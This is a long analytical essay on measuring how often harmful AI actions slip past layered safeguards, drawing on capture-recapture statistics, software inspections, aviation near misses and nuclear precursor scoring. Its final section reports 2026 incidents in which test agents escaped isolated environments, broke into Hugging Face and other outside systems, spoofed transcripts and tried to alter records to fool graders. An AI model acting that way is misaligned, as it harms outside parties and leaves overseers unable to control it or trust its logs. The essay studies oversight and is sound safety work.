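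Planted attempts in live traffic can also help estimate the number of real ones. If a safeguard catches 45 of 50 planted attempts (90%) and 900 real ones, there were probably about 900 / 0.9 = 1,000 real attempts.

Planted attempts take work to make because each one has to look real but do no damage if it leaks. The main risk is that they are easier to catch than the real ones. In the version of the example with hard and easy attempts, a fifth of the real attempts are hard, and all 10 leaks come from those. If only a twentieth of the planted attempts were hard, the test would predict 2.5 leaks per 1,000 instead of 10. Testers also can't plant a kind of attempt that nobody has thought of.

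### Auditing what got through

An audit of a random sample of passed actions can find failures that nobody anticipated, and it doesn't assume that the safeguards are independent. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) used such an audit to check four AI models that searched 15,600 annual reports of American companies for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Two other AI models read a sample of the reports in full. Of 220 sampled reports in which all four models had found no limit, 16 contained one.

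Gun estimates that 5.2% of these unanimous negatives were wrong, and that all four models missed about one in eight of the reports that contained a limit. The figure falls to about 1% if only the plainest kind of limit counts. The models failed together because of rules they shared, which caused all 16 misses in the audit. In five cases, for instance, the limit was outside the passages that the system had selected for the models to read.

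This worked because the limits were common, appearing in about 31% of the reports. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), 13% of job postings have a certain feature and an AI labeller misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain about 18 misses, and the precision of any correction depends on those few. Leaks are far rarer. In the invented example, an audit of 10,000 passed actions has about a 1% chance of including any of the 10 leaks. Scaling up the result would give an estimate of 1,000 leaks if the audit found one and zero if it found none.

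Medical researchers have the same difficulty. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a standard correction by Begg and Greenes, which uses the proportion of people with the disease among those who had the confirming test to estimate how many of the others have it. But in the simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, such corrections failed when a test missed few cases.

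Auditors can improve their chances of finding leaks by sampling suspicious actions more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. An AI model labels roughly 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. Items with high risk scores are more likely to enter the sample, and the analysis gives them correspondingly less weight to keep the estimate unbiased. Sampling this way made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the samples. Scores from the safeguards would help much less in finding leaks, because a leak is an action that every safeguard judged acceptable.

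The auditor's own errors can also swamp the result. If 0.1% of items break the rules and the auditor wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items are false alarms. With one leak per million passed actions, the same auditor would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every leak. Let *s* be the share of actions that the auditor flags, *f* the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags, and *r* the share of leaks it recognises. The standard correction is

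true leak rate = (*s* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Here, a 1% error in the estimate of *f* would be ten times as large as the leak rate, so people have to check the flagged actions. In another of Gun's tests, an AI auditor disagreed with the unanimous answer of twelve models on 11 sampled documents. Gun found that the auditor was wrong on seven, the twelve models were wrong on two, and two were unclear.

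### Counting what nobody saw

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of the population. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many harmful attempts two safeguards both missed.

Let *N* be the unknown number of attempts, and suppose that two safeguards catch them independently, with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. On average:

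- One catches *n*₁ = *Np*₁ attempts.
- The other catches *n*₂ = *Np*₂.
- Both catch the same *m* = *Np*₁*p*₂.

Multiplying *n*₁ by *n*₂ and dividing by *m* cancels the unknown probabilities:

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) derive an equivalent formula for the number of failures both safeguards missed: multiply the number only the first caught by the number only the second caught, then divide by *m*, the number both caught. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) makes clear that the method needs all three counts, so a log that records only the first safeguard to catch each failure is not enough.

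In the example, the rule catches 800 attempts, reviewer A catches 900, and they share 720. The estimate is

800 × 900 / 720 = 1,000,

which is the true number. The rule and A caught 980 different attempts between them, so the formula correctly implies 20 joint misses.

Reviewers A and B catch 900 each and share 850, which gives

900 × 900 / 850 ≈ 953.

The two reviewers caught 950 different attempts, so the formula implies about 3 joint misses, but there are actually 50. A large overlap lowers the formula's estimate, and these reviewers overlap because they find the same attempts easy. If B were an exact copy of A, both would catch the same 900 attempts, and the formula would imply no joint misses even though there would be 100. When two safeguards tend to miss the same attempts, the estimate is useful only as a lower limit.

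Gun's audit shows the same effect in real data. A more elaborate statistical model, fitted only to the four AI models' answers, estimated that a negative answer shared by all four had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The audit's estimate was about 1 in 20.

The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) discusses an attempt to count citations in a mathematical text by searching for labels and for names. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, partly because a writer who uses one doesn't need the other. This small overlap inflated the estimated total. Similarly, the alternative rule described earlier, which misses a quarter of the easy attempts and none of the hard ones, shares 700 catches with reviewer A, so the formula implies 29 joint misses when there are none.

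False alarms inflate the estimate much more. If the developer counted A's 40,000 false alarms as catches, the estimate from the rule and A would rise to about 45,000 harmful attempts.

### Evidence from software inspections

Researchers at Bell Labs began applying capture-recapture to software in 1992. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap between the defects they find suggests how many remain and whether the document needs another inspection. This estimate matters because inspections find only 57% of defects on average, according to a review that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite.

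*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on real inspections with a known number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and none of the models was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, which is discouraging for a developer with only two or three safeguards. An earlier paper, Briand, El Emam and Freimut's *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, warns that even models that usually do well occasionally produce extreme errors.

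That paper also tests another method, which plots how many inspectors found each defect and extends the curve to estimate the total. In one inspection, the team had found 13 of 15 defects, but the method estimated a total of about 28, which is 87% too high. Inspectors' own judgement may be a reasonable alternative. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors estimated what share of the defects they had found. The median error was zero, but individual estimates could be far too high or too low.

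For teams of two, El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 48 combinations of inspectors and defects. The best model was Chapman's version of the formula,

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1,

which led to better decisions than never reinspecting. Chapman's version corrects a bias in small samples, not dependence, so it still gives 953 for reviewers A and B.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam used past experience to adjust estimates that were too low. A developer could similarly measure how much the reviewers overlap on labelled attempts and use that to correct the live estimate. This works only if live attempts resemble the labelled ones, and Briand and colleagues found theoretical and practical limits to calibrating on earlier inspections.

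### Three or more safeguards

Verdicts from a third safeguard can reveal some of the dependence between the other two. One approach is to count the two dependent safeguards as one. At least one reviewer catches 950 attempts, the rule catches 800, and 760 are in both groups. The formula gives 950 × 800 / 760 = 1,000 attempts in total, which correctly puts the number of leaks at 10. The method assumes that the rule's catches are independent of the reviewers'.

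A log-linear model can allow every pair of safeguards to be dependent. It assumes only that the dependence between two of them, measured by the odds ratio, is the same whether the third catches the attempt or misses it. In the example, the model also gives an estimate of 10 leaks.

The jackknife allows for some attempts being harder to catch than others. Its simplest version estimates how many attempts every safeguard missed by multiplying the number that exactly one safeguard caught by (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of safeguards. In this example, this gives 60 × 2/3 = 40 leaks, four times the actual number. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations for software recommend the jackknife.

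Now suppose the rule also has trouble with hard attempts, missing half of them and an eighth of the easy ones. It still misses 200 in total, but there are 25 leaks.

| Method | Estimated leaks, original example | Estimated leaks, if the rule also has trouble with hard attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Merging the reviewers | 10 | 6 |
| Log-linear model | 10 | 145 |
| Jackknife | 40 | 50 |
| **True number** | **10** | **25** |

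The developer could notice that merging is wrong in the second case, because the rule catches 85% of the attempts that both reviewers catch but only half of those that only one reviewer catches. The log-linear model fits every recorded count perfectly, yet its estimate is still off by 120. Any estimate of what all the safeguards missed depends on an assumption that the developer cannot test using the recorded catches.

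Adding more safeguards of the same kind may not improve the estimate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated repeated AI ratings with a correlation of 0.9. A model that treated the ratings as independent had a bias of −0.225 with three ratings per item and −0.216 with twenty.

### Counting the unlogged actions of AI agents

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) is the most thorough recent use of capture-recapture on AI systems. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the software that delivered two of the logs. A third record came from the final state of the system the agents had worked on, such as which database entries had changed. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them were in none of the three records.

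Theodoro merged the two logs and compared them with the final state, much like merging the reviewers and comparing them with the rule. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, and the median error was about 4 actions. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults. If those count as failures, the success rate is just under 90%, and the study no longer shows that the method met its 90% target. With the two logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. The same outages had affected both logs, so comparing them did not reveal the actions missing from both.

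In simulations, the method also failed without any warning in its output. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, the share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened. Matching records by what an action did, rather than by an exact identifier, reduced the share to 40% on one set of tasks.

Theodoro cites two other uses from 2026. Daishiro Hirashima estimated how complete AI security audits were, and Parit Kansal used the verdicts of AI judges to estimate the number of labelling errors. Kansal's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count of the errors found.

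Theodoro's main result supports estimates of lost records better than estimates of leaks. An outage removes whatever is in the log at the time, but a safeguard misses an attempt because of its content, which may also make the other safeguards miss it. To check this, the developer needs examples that every safeguard missed, which only planted attempts or an audit can provide.

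## Near misses in aviation and nuclear power

Airlines and nuclear plants have too few accidents to learn much from counting them, and nobody can stage a mid-air collision to see which safeguard prevents it. Investigators in both industries therefore study near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, either because a safeguard worked or by luck. In the invented example, an attempt that gets past the rule and reviewer A before reviewer B stops it is a near miss.

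### Two ways to read a near miss

People can interpret that event as the defence working, since developers add a third safeguard to catch what the other two miss, or as the defence almost failing, since reviewer B misses half of the attempts that reach it. Both interpretations are accurate, but they lead people to act differently.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers judge near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. In one of their experiments, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive it in bad weather. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group took more risks, although the calculated risk was the same for both groups.

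The way a near miss is described also affects how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin studied decisions about hurricanes and oil drilling in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012). People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took fewer precautions afterwards, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more.

Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. Tinsley and colleagues define near misses as events that avoid disaster by chance, whereas reviewer B's catch is evidence, though weak, that B is reliable. Suppose a developer thinks B is equally likely to miss 10% or 50% of the attempts that reach it, which gives an expected miss rate of 30%. One catch lowers that rate only to 24%. The event is also evidence against the rule and reviewer A, which both missed the attempt.

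### Grading each barrier

A record of near misses is more useful if it names the safeguard that prevented the failure, but many near misses go unrecognized when checking stops at the first catch. If the checks in the example run in the order of rule, reviewer A, then reviewer B, only the 10 attempts that B alone caught look like near misses. The 40 that only the rule caught look routine because the reviewers never see them, so nobody learns that both would have missed them.

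The UK Airprox Board, a joint civil and military body, has one of the most detailed schemes for grading safeguards, which it calls barriers. An airprox is an event in which a pilot or controller believes that aircraft came close enough to endanger safety. The UK Airprox Board's *Airprox barrier assessment* describes the method, which has four main steps:

1. Assign a weight to each of nine barriers, according to the type of airspace. Pilots looking out for each other ("see and avoid") counts for 20% in uncontrolled airspace but 5% in controlled airspace, where controllers keep aircraft apart.
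2. Grade how far each barrier was available and how well people used it.
3. Combine these grades into a verdict of fully effective, partially effective or ineffective, or record that the barrier was absent or unused.
4. List the contributory factors and put the whole event in a risk category from A to E. Categories A and B mean that there was a risk of collision, C that safety was reduced without such a risk, D that there is too little information, and E that safety was normal.

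The second step separates having a safeguard from using it. If only one of two aircraft has a collision warning device, the barrier is only partially available, but it is fully effective if that aircraft's pilot uses the warning to get out of the way in good time.

On 21 November 2025, two light aircraft nearly collided near Newbury in southern England. The UK Airprox Board's *Airprox Report No 2025243* describes an Explorer flying west while an instructor demonstrated its electronic display, and a Cessna 172 flying south at nearly the same height. The Explorer's student pilot glimpsed the Cessna just ahead and pushed the nose down. The Cessna's pilot saw the Explorer too late to react. Radar showed them 200 feet apart vertically and less than 0.1 nautical miles (185 metres) apart horizontally. The instructor rated the risk of collision as high, the Cessna's pilot rated it as low, and the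 Board rated it as category B.

| Barrier | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' compliance with rules | Fully effective | Both pilots followed the relevant rules |
| Planning and execution | Partially effective | Neither pilot asked for a radar-based service |
| Pilots' awareness of the other aircraft | Ineffective | Neither knew about the other before seeing it |
| Electronic warnings in the aircraft | Absent | Neither aircraft had an additional device |
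| See and avoid | Partially effective | Both pilots saw the other aircraft late |
| Four barriers on the ground | Played no part | Neither pilot spoke to the nearby controllers |

The UK Airprox Board's *Director UKAB's Monthly Update* (2026) adds that members discussed whether see and avoid had failed completely, but settled on "partially effective" because there had been at least some effort to keep the aircraft apart. The Board credits the student's dive with increasing the separation, but this does not establish that the aircraft would otherwise have collided. Establishing that would require estimating both flight paths without the dive.

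The verdict on rules has a different problem, because a barrier can receive the top rating without having done anything to prevent the failure. Both pilots followed the rules and still ended up on crossing courses at about the same altitude.

The weights don't measure what each barrier contributed either. Experienced pilots and controllers chose them by judgement, and each barrier's weight is the same for every event in the same type of airspace. A weight of 20% therefore doesn't mean that see and avoid prevents a fifth of collisions. The weights also add up to 100%, as if the barriers contributed separately, although the Board stresses that the barriers affect one another. At Newbury, for example, the decision not to ask for a radar service also made the pilots less aware of each other.

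### What a year of near misses contains

The Board assessed 298 events in 2024, according to the UK Airprox Board's *Analysis of Airprox in UK Airspace*. Of these, 208 involved two crewed aircraft, and 75 of the 208 carried a risk of collision. Comparing these 75 with the events in which safety was normal shows large differences in how often three of the barriers were fully effective:

| Barrier | Events with a risk of collision | Events with normal safety |
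|---|---:|---:|
| Pilots' awareness of the other aircraft | 4% | 32.5% |
| Electronic warnings in the aircraft | 7.5% | 60% |
| Controllers' awareness of the aircraft | 7.5% | 37.5% |

The most useful finding is that in 69.5% of the events with a risk of collision, at least one aircraft had an electronic warning device but it was ineffective, often because it was incompatible with the other aircraft's equipment. Both aircraft lacked a device in only 18% of these events. Counting installed devices would therefore have greatly overestimated how well this barrier worked.

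These figures still can't give a barrier's miss rate, because they leave out flights that nobody reported. If a warning leads a pilot to turn away several miles early, there is no airprox, so the records don't show that the device worked. Records of near misses therefore tend to understate the effect of safeguards that act early, as they did for the rule in the invented example.

The UK Airprox Board also found that 94% of events in which see and avoid was fully effective carried no risk of collision. This is partly true by definition, because the grade for see and avoid and the risk category both depend on how close the aircraft came. They would often agree even if see and avoid made little difference. At Newbury, for example, the Board could not grade see and avoid as fully effective because neither pilot had seen the other in time to increase the separation much.

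### How much protection was left

Many airlines use a quicker method called event risk classification, which a working group of aviation safety specialists known as ARMS published in 2010. It asks two questions about an event. If it had turned into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been? And how effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident? The answers give a score:

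| Most credible accident | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Catastrophic | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |

An event that could not have become an accident scores 1. The second question is about the barriers that had not yet failed, so an event can score highly even though nobody was hurt. "Not effective" covers cases in which only luck or exceptional skill prevented the accident. For Newbury, where the credible accident was catastrophic, the analyst has to make a difficult judgment about whether luck was involved. The score is 500 if the student's dive counts as a weak barrier that worked, and 2,500 if the student was simply lucky to look up in time.

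Since 1976, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Analysts remove names and other identifying details, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The people involved describe how a problem arose and how it was handled, and NASA records who or what detected it.

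That field is close to a first-to-stop log. It might record that a controller noticed an aircraft at the wrong height, but not whether the cockpit alarm would have sounded a few seconds later. NASA does not verify most of the accounts, and nobody knows what share of events people report. The database can therefore show that a type of failure happens and give a lower limit on how often, but it can't establish a rate or show that one safeguard is more reliable than another.

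### Accident precursors at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have risk models built from fault trees and event trees, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can rate an event with a probability instead of a verbal category. An expert committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, and the NRC set up its accident sequence precursor programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. A precursor is an event or fault that makes damage to the reactor core substantially more likely.

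The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. A national laboratory first screens the reports that plants must file and discards about 85% of them. For each remaining event, an analyst changes the plant's model to match what happened, for example by treating a broken pump as certain to fail. The analyst then considers what the crew could have repaired or replaced with other equipment, recalculates the risk, and tests the most uncertain assumptions. If the result exceeds the threshold, the plant has 30 days to comment.

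The calculation depends on whether something set off a possible accident sequence, such as a loss of power from the grid. If it did, the score is the conditional core damage probability:

CCDP = P(core damage | the initiating event and the failures that came with it).

If equipment was faulty but nothing set off an accident, the score is the increase in core damage probability while the fault lasted. For small probabilities, this is approximately

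ΔCDP ≈ (*r*₁ − *r*₀) × *t*,

where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the rates of core damage with and without the fault, and *t* is how long it lasted. The usual threshold for a precursor is one in a million. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000. The fault it found at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, where the lid of the reactor vessel had degraded, scored 6 in 1,000 even though no accident had begun.

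On 10 August 2020, a windstorm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the grid. Both emergency diesel generators worked, but the NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) did not treat them as certain to work, and it put the conditional probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000. According to the NRC's *IN 2021-03* (2021), most of this came from the possibility that both generators would fail along with two systems for injecting cooling water.

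The same model can measure a safeguard's marginal contribution to one event. After the Fukushima disaster, American plants acquired portable pumps and generators under a programme called FLEX. The physicist Edwin Lyman, quoted in Beyond Nuclear's *Fukushima 10 years later*, noted that Duane Arnold's score would have been nearly 1% if this equipment had not been counted. FLEX therefore reduced the calculated risk by a factor of about 12, although the plant didn't need it during the storm because its own generators worked. This factor is the right figure for deciding whether to keep FLEX, but it doesn't imply that FLEX prevented a meltdown.

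Two faults that overlap in time can matter much more than either fault alone, so the NRC looks for such overlaps even after an event is over. In its example, a reactor shuts down without trouble and doesn't need one of its backup cooling systems. Twenty days later, that system fails a test, and engineers conclude that it would also have failed on the day of the shutdown, so the shutdown was more dangerous than anyone knew at the time. Analysts can still miss these overlaps, because plants do not usually have to report the failure of one part of a system that has several.

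The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts ten precursors in 2024, nine from the year's 165 event reports and one from an inspection finding. There were 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of the 74, one of them the Duane Arnold storm, account for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of precursors is a poor guide to how much danger there was.

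The number of precursors also depends on the threshold. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 scored 6 in a million but did not count as a precursor, because the threshold for it was 18 in a million. When an event shuts down a reactor, the NRC raises the threshold to match the score of a standard type of serious shutdown at the same plant.

### Scoring an attempt in the invented example

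The NRC's method is easy to apply to the table of verdicts. The score is the probability that an attempt leaks, given which safeguards have already missed it:

| Safeguards that have missed | Probability of a leak | Probability if misses were independent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rule | 5% | 1% |
| Reviewer A | 10% | 2% |
| Rule and A | 50% | 10% |
| A and B | 20% | 20% |

If the rule and reviewer A have both missed, 20 attempts are left, and B misses 10 of them. If both reviewers have missed, 50 are left, and the rule misses 10. A near miss stopped only by B is therefore much more serious than one stopped only by the rule. Assuming independence would reverse this ranking, because B would appear to be a better last safeguard than the rule.

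The score also depends on why reviewer A missed the attempt. In the earlier fault tree, A can miss because of a cause it shares with B or because of a separate one. If investigators find that A missed from the separate cause, B's chance of missing is about 10%. If they find the shared cause, B is certain to miss. If they establish neither, the chance is 50%. An analyst who marks A as broken and leaves B's ordinary miss rate unchanged would score every such event at 10%, which understates the danger unless A's fault was separate.

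With the right score, near misses can help estimate leaks. If the last safeguard misses a share *q* of the attempts that reach it, then

leaks ≈ near misses × *q* / (1 − *q*).

Reviewer B stops 10 attempts that the rule and A missed. With *q* = 0.5, the formula gives 10 leaks, which is correct. With B's overall miss rate of 0.1, it gives about 1. The developer can't learn *q* from the near misses, because they include only the attempts that B caught.

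Under the formula, near misses can also fall because a safeguard got worse. If reviewer B missed 15 of the 20 attempts that reach it, near misses would fall from 10 to 5 and leaks would rise from 10 to 15. A manager who saw only the near misses might wrongly conclude that safety had improved.

### Events that nobody reports

A drop in the count can also mean that people have stopped reporting. The UK Airprox Board's *Individual Airprox reports in 2025* has gaps in its numbering because the Board does not process events that the reporter withdraws. The Board also describes a pilot who took evasive action to avoid an aircraft performing aerobatics. When a controller asked about filing a report, the pilot answered that there was "not much point in it".

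Some near misses go unreported because nobody notices them. In 2024 the Board fully evaluated 16 encounters with drones, and in all but one the pilot of the crewed aircraft never knew the drone was there. If the drone's operator had not noticed either, nobody would have reported the encounter. An AI system's harmful action would likewise go unreported if it failed by luck without triggering any alarm.

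Reports of airprox rose by about 10% in 2024, and the Board thinks its efforts to encourage reporting may be one reason. Reports can rise even when safety improves. If near misses fall from 1,000 to 800 in a year while the share that people report rises from 20% to 30%, the number of reports goes up from 200 to 240. An organisation that rewards teams for having few near misses may therefore get fewer reports without getting any safer.

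### Luck and hindsight

In April 2025, a glider and a military tanker aircraft passed within 50 feet of each other over eastern England. The British Gliding Association's *JS1 / KC135 airprox* (2025) reports that the UK Airprox Board rated both the planning and the pilots' awareness of the other aircraft as ineffective. More generally, the Board writes that often only the quality of a pilot's lookout, "or indeed providence", prevents a collision when there is a risk of one.

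Luck alone can produce many near misses for every collision. Suppose that two aircraft collide if their centres pass within 10 metres of each other, and that pilots report every pass within 100 metres. If the paths are random and nobody takes avoiding action, the chance that a pass within 100 metres is a collision equals the ratio of the areas of circles with those radii, which is 10²/100², or 1 in 100. There would be 99 near misses for every collision on average, and anyone who assumed that a safeguard had prevented a collision each time would be wrong about all 99.

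If aircraft flew random paths, a quarter of all passes within 100 metres would also be within 50 metres. If the true share is much lower, something is probably keeping the aircraft apart. Pilots are more likely to report the closest passes, which makes the true share harder to estimate, but even a rough comparison is better than counting every survival as a success for the safeguards.

Hindsight also distorts the grading. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in a set of cases, varying only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of care rated appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one. A near miss has a good outcome, so the same bias should make its safeguards look better than they would after an accident in which everyone had acted the same way.

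The NRC's method reduces this bias because equipment that worked keeps its ordinary probability of failure, as at Duane Arnold. Some bias remains because analysts know that the plant survived when they judge whether a tired crew would have recovered a failed system. Giving some reviewers the record only up to the moment of danger would show how much knowing the outcome affects the grades.

### Heinrich's ratio

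The most famous claim about near misses is that they occur in a fixed ratio to serious accidents. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw this as a pyramid, and many have concluded that reducing the accidents without injury at the bottom will reduce the major injuries at the top in proportion.

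This has some merit when all the events share a cause. If workers keep slipping on the same wet stairs, most will be unhurt and a few will break bones, and drying the stairs will prevent both. Some ratios are also fairly stable. In 2024, about 36% of reported British events between crewed aircraft carried a risk of collision, only slightly below the ten-year average. But this ratio counts only reported events, so it partly reflects what pilots choose to report.

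The critics mainly object that minor and major accidents often have different causes. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. The explosion happened after a tower overfilled with flammable liquid, and preventing slips and falls did nothing to stop that. Other critics point out that nobody can check Heinrich's original records and later studies in other workplaces found different ratios. The NRC's figures are also evidence against a fixed ratio, since two precursors accounted for most of a decade's risk.

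The invented example shows how a ratio can mislead even when every event is of the same general kind. The rule misses 200 attempts and 10 of them leak, a ratio of 20 misses to 1 leak. If developers fixed only the rule's 160 easy misses, there would still be 10 leaks, but a manager who trusted the ratio would expect 2.

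## What AI incident reports say about which safeguard worked

AI developers have no equivalent of aviation's barrier grades or nuclear power's risk scores, but several published detailed incident reports in 2026. In most of the incidents, an agent under test took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The developer's own safeguards rarely limited the harm, and the developer often found out about the incident weeks or months later.

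### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents running these models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and describes a series of warnings before and after it:

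- **26 May:** At around this time, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet against the rules.
- **27 June:** A security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** A second alert followed the failure of an overloaded internal service. Responders took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
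- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.
- **19 July:** A third alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI compared notes with Hugging Face and realised that its agents were probably the attackers.

The third alert came six days after the intrusion, so it can't have ended the intrusion. By the time OpenAI shared its findings, Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials that the agents had obtained, and its access controls had refused some of the agents' requests. Hugging Face's own safeguards, rather than OpenAI's, are therefore the most likely to have limited the harm to Hugging Face. But the dates are also consistent with the agents stopping because their test runs ended, in which case luck limited the harm.

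OpenAI's response probably reduced the harm to OpenAI. On 19 July, agents had administrator control over part of its research systems, and responders removed that control within about a day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked but people didn't stop the test, so a more sensitive tool would not have helped.

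It is less clear that stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented the intrusion, because the agents got out in July by a different route, after the repairs. But OpenAI writes that some of these agents had been trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available, so an earlier stop might have kept them from learning to look for such things.

### Safeguards that were absent

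OpenAI ran the test without several safeguards that its customers' systems have, and later checked what they would have done:

- Classifiers that block dangerous hacking tasks would have flagged the models' answers in the test as unsafe.
- A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session OpenAI tried it on.
- With the software and instructions that customers get, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall by a factor of more than 100.
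- The monitor that OpenAI now runs on models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the intrusion.

The first result has little practical value, because classifiers that block hacking would also have prevented OpenAI from measuring how well the models hack. The third comes closest to a control ablation, but that experiment changed the software and the instructions at the same time, and OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary.

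The fourth is the most useful, since a monitor can watch a hacking test without interfering with it. But OpenAI expanded and revised its monitoring after the incident, so catching that incident is an easy test of the new monitoring. Paging the team would not have been enough, as the events of 27 June showed. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity may matter as much as the monitor.

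In September, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot, and an automated monitor detected it within 15 minutes. That quick detection makes the incident better evidence that monitoring has improved. A developer's safeguard clearly ended the activity here, though it is hard to know what the agent would have done with more time.

Another OpenAI case took much longer to come to light. One of the company's agents breached an Australian government health-data portal in June, but the government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

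### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spend six days at the company investigating the Hugging Face incident. The investigation, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concentrated on 7–13 July. That period includes the intrusion but not the events that matter most for judging OpenAI's safeguards: the alert of 27 June, the repairs of 5 July and the response after 16 July.

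Anyone using a log to decide which safeguard worked needs to know that the agent could not write to it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, about 700 took part in the attack, and 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. OpenAI writes that models sometimes tried to alter their records to fool the automated grader, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true if they concern different records.

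### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic found its most serious incidents by searching old transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth, which happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

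Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

In one of the first three incidents, the model itself limited the harm. The Decoder reports that it recognised that the system it had entered had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped without being told. The other two models did not stop on their own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes in a related item that, according to Google, its Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies during a test in May and stopped each time. A model's restraint can count as a safeguard, since developers train for it, but it worked in only one of the first three incidents,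 so it is a poor choice for the last safeguard.

Anthropic also thinks a prompt stating clearly which systems were off limits might have prevented all three. Testers could check this by rerunning the tests in a sealed copy of the environment, with the original prompt and with a clearer one.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, reports that models used several other configuration errors in the company's test environments, but that none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. It would help to know whether another safeguard stopped the models in these near misses or they just had no reason to go further.

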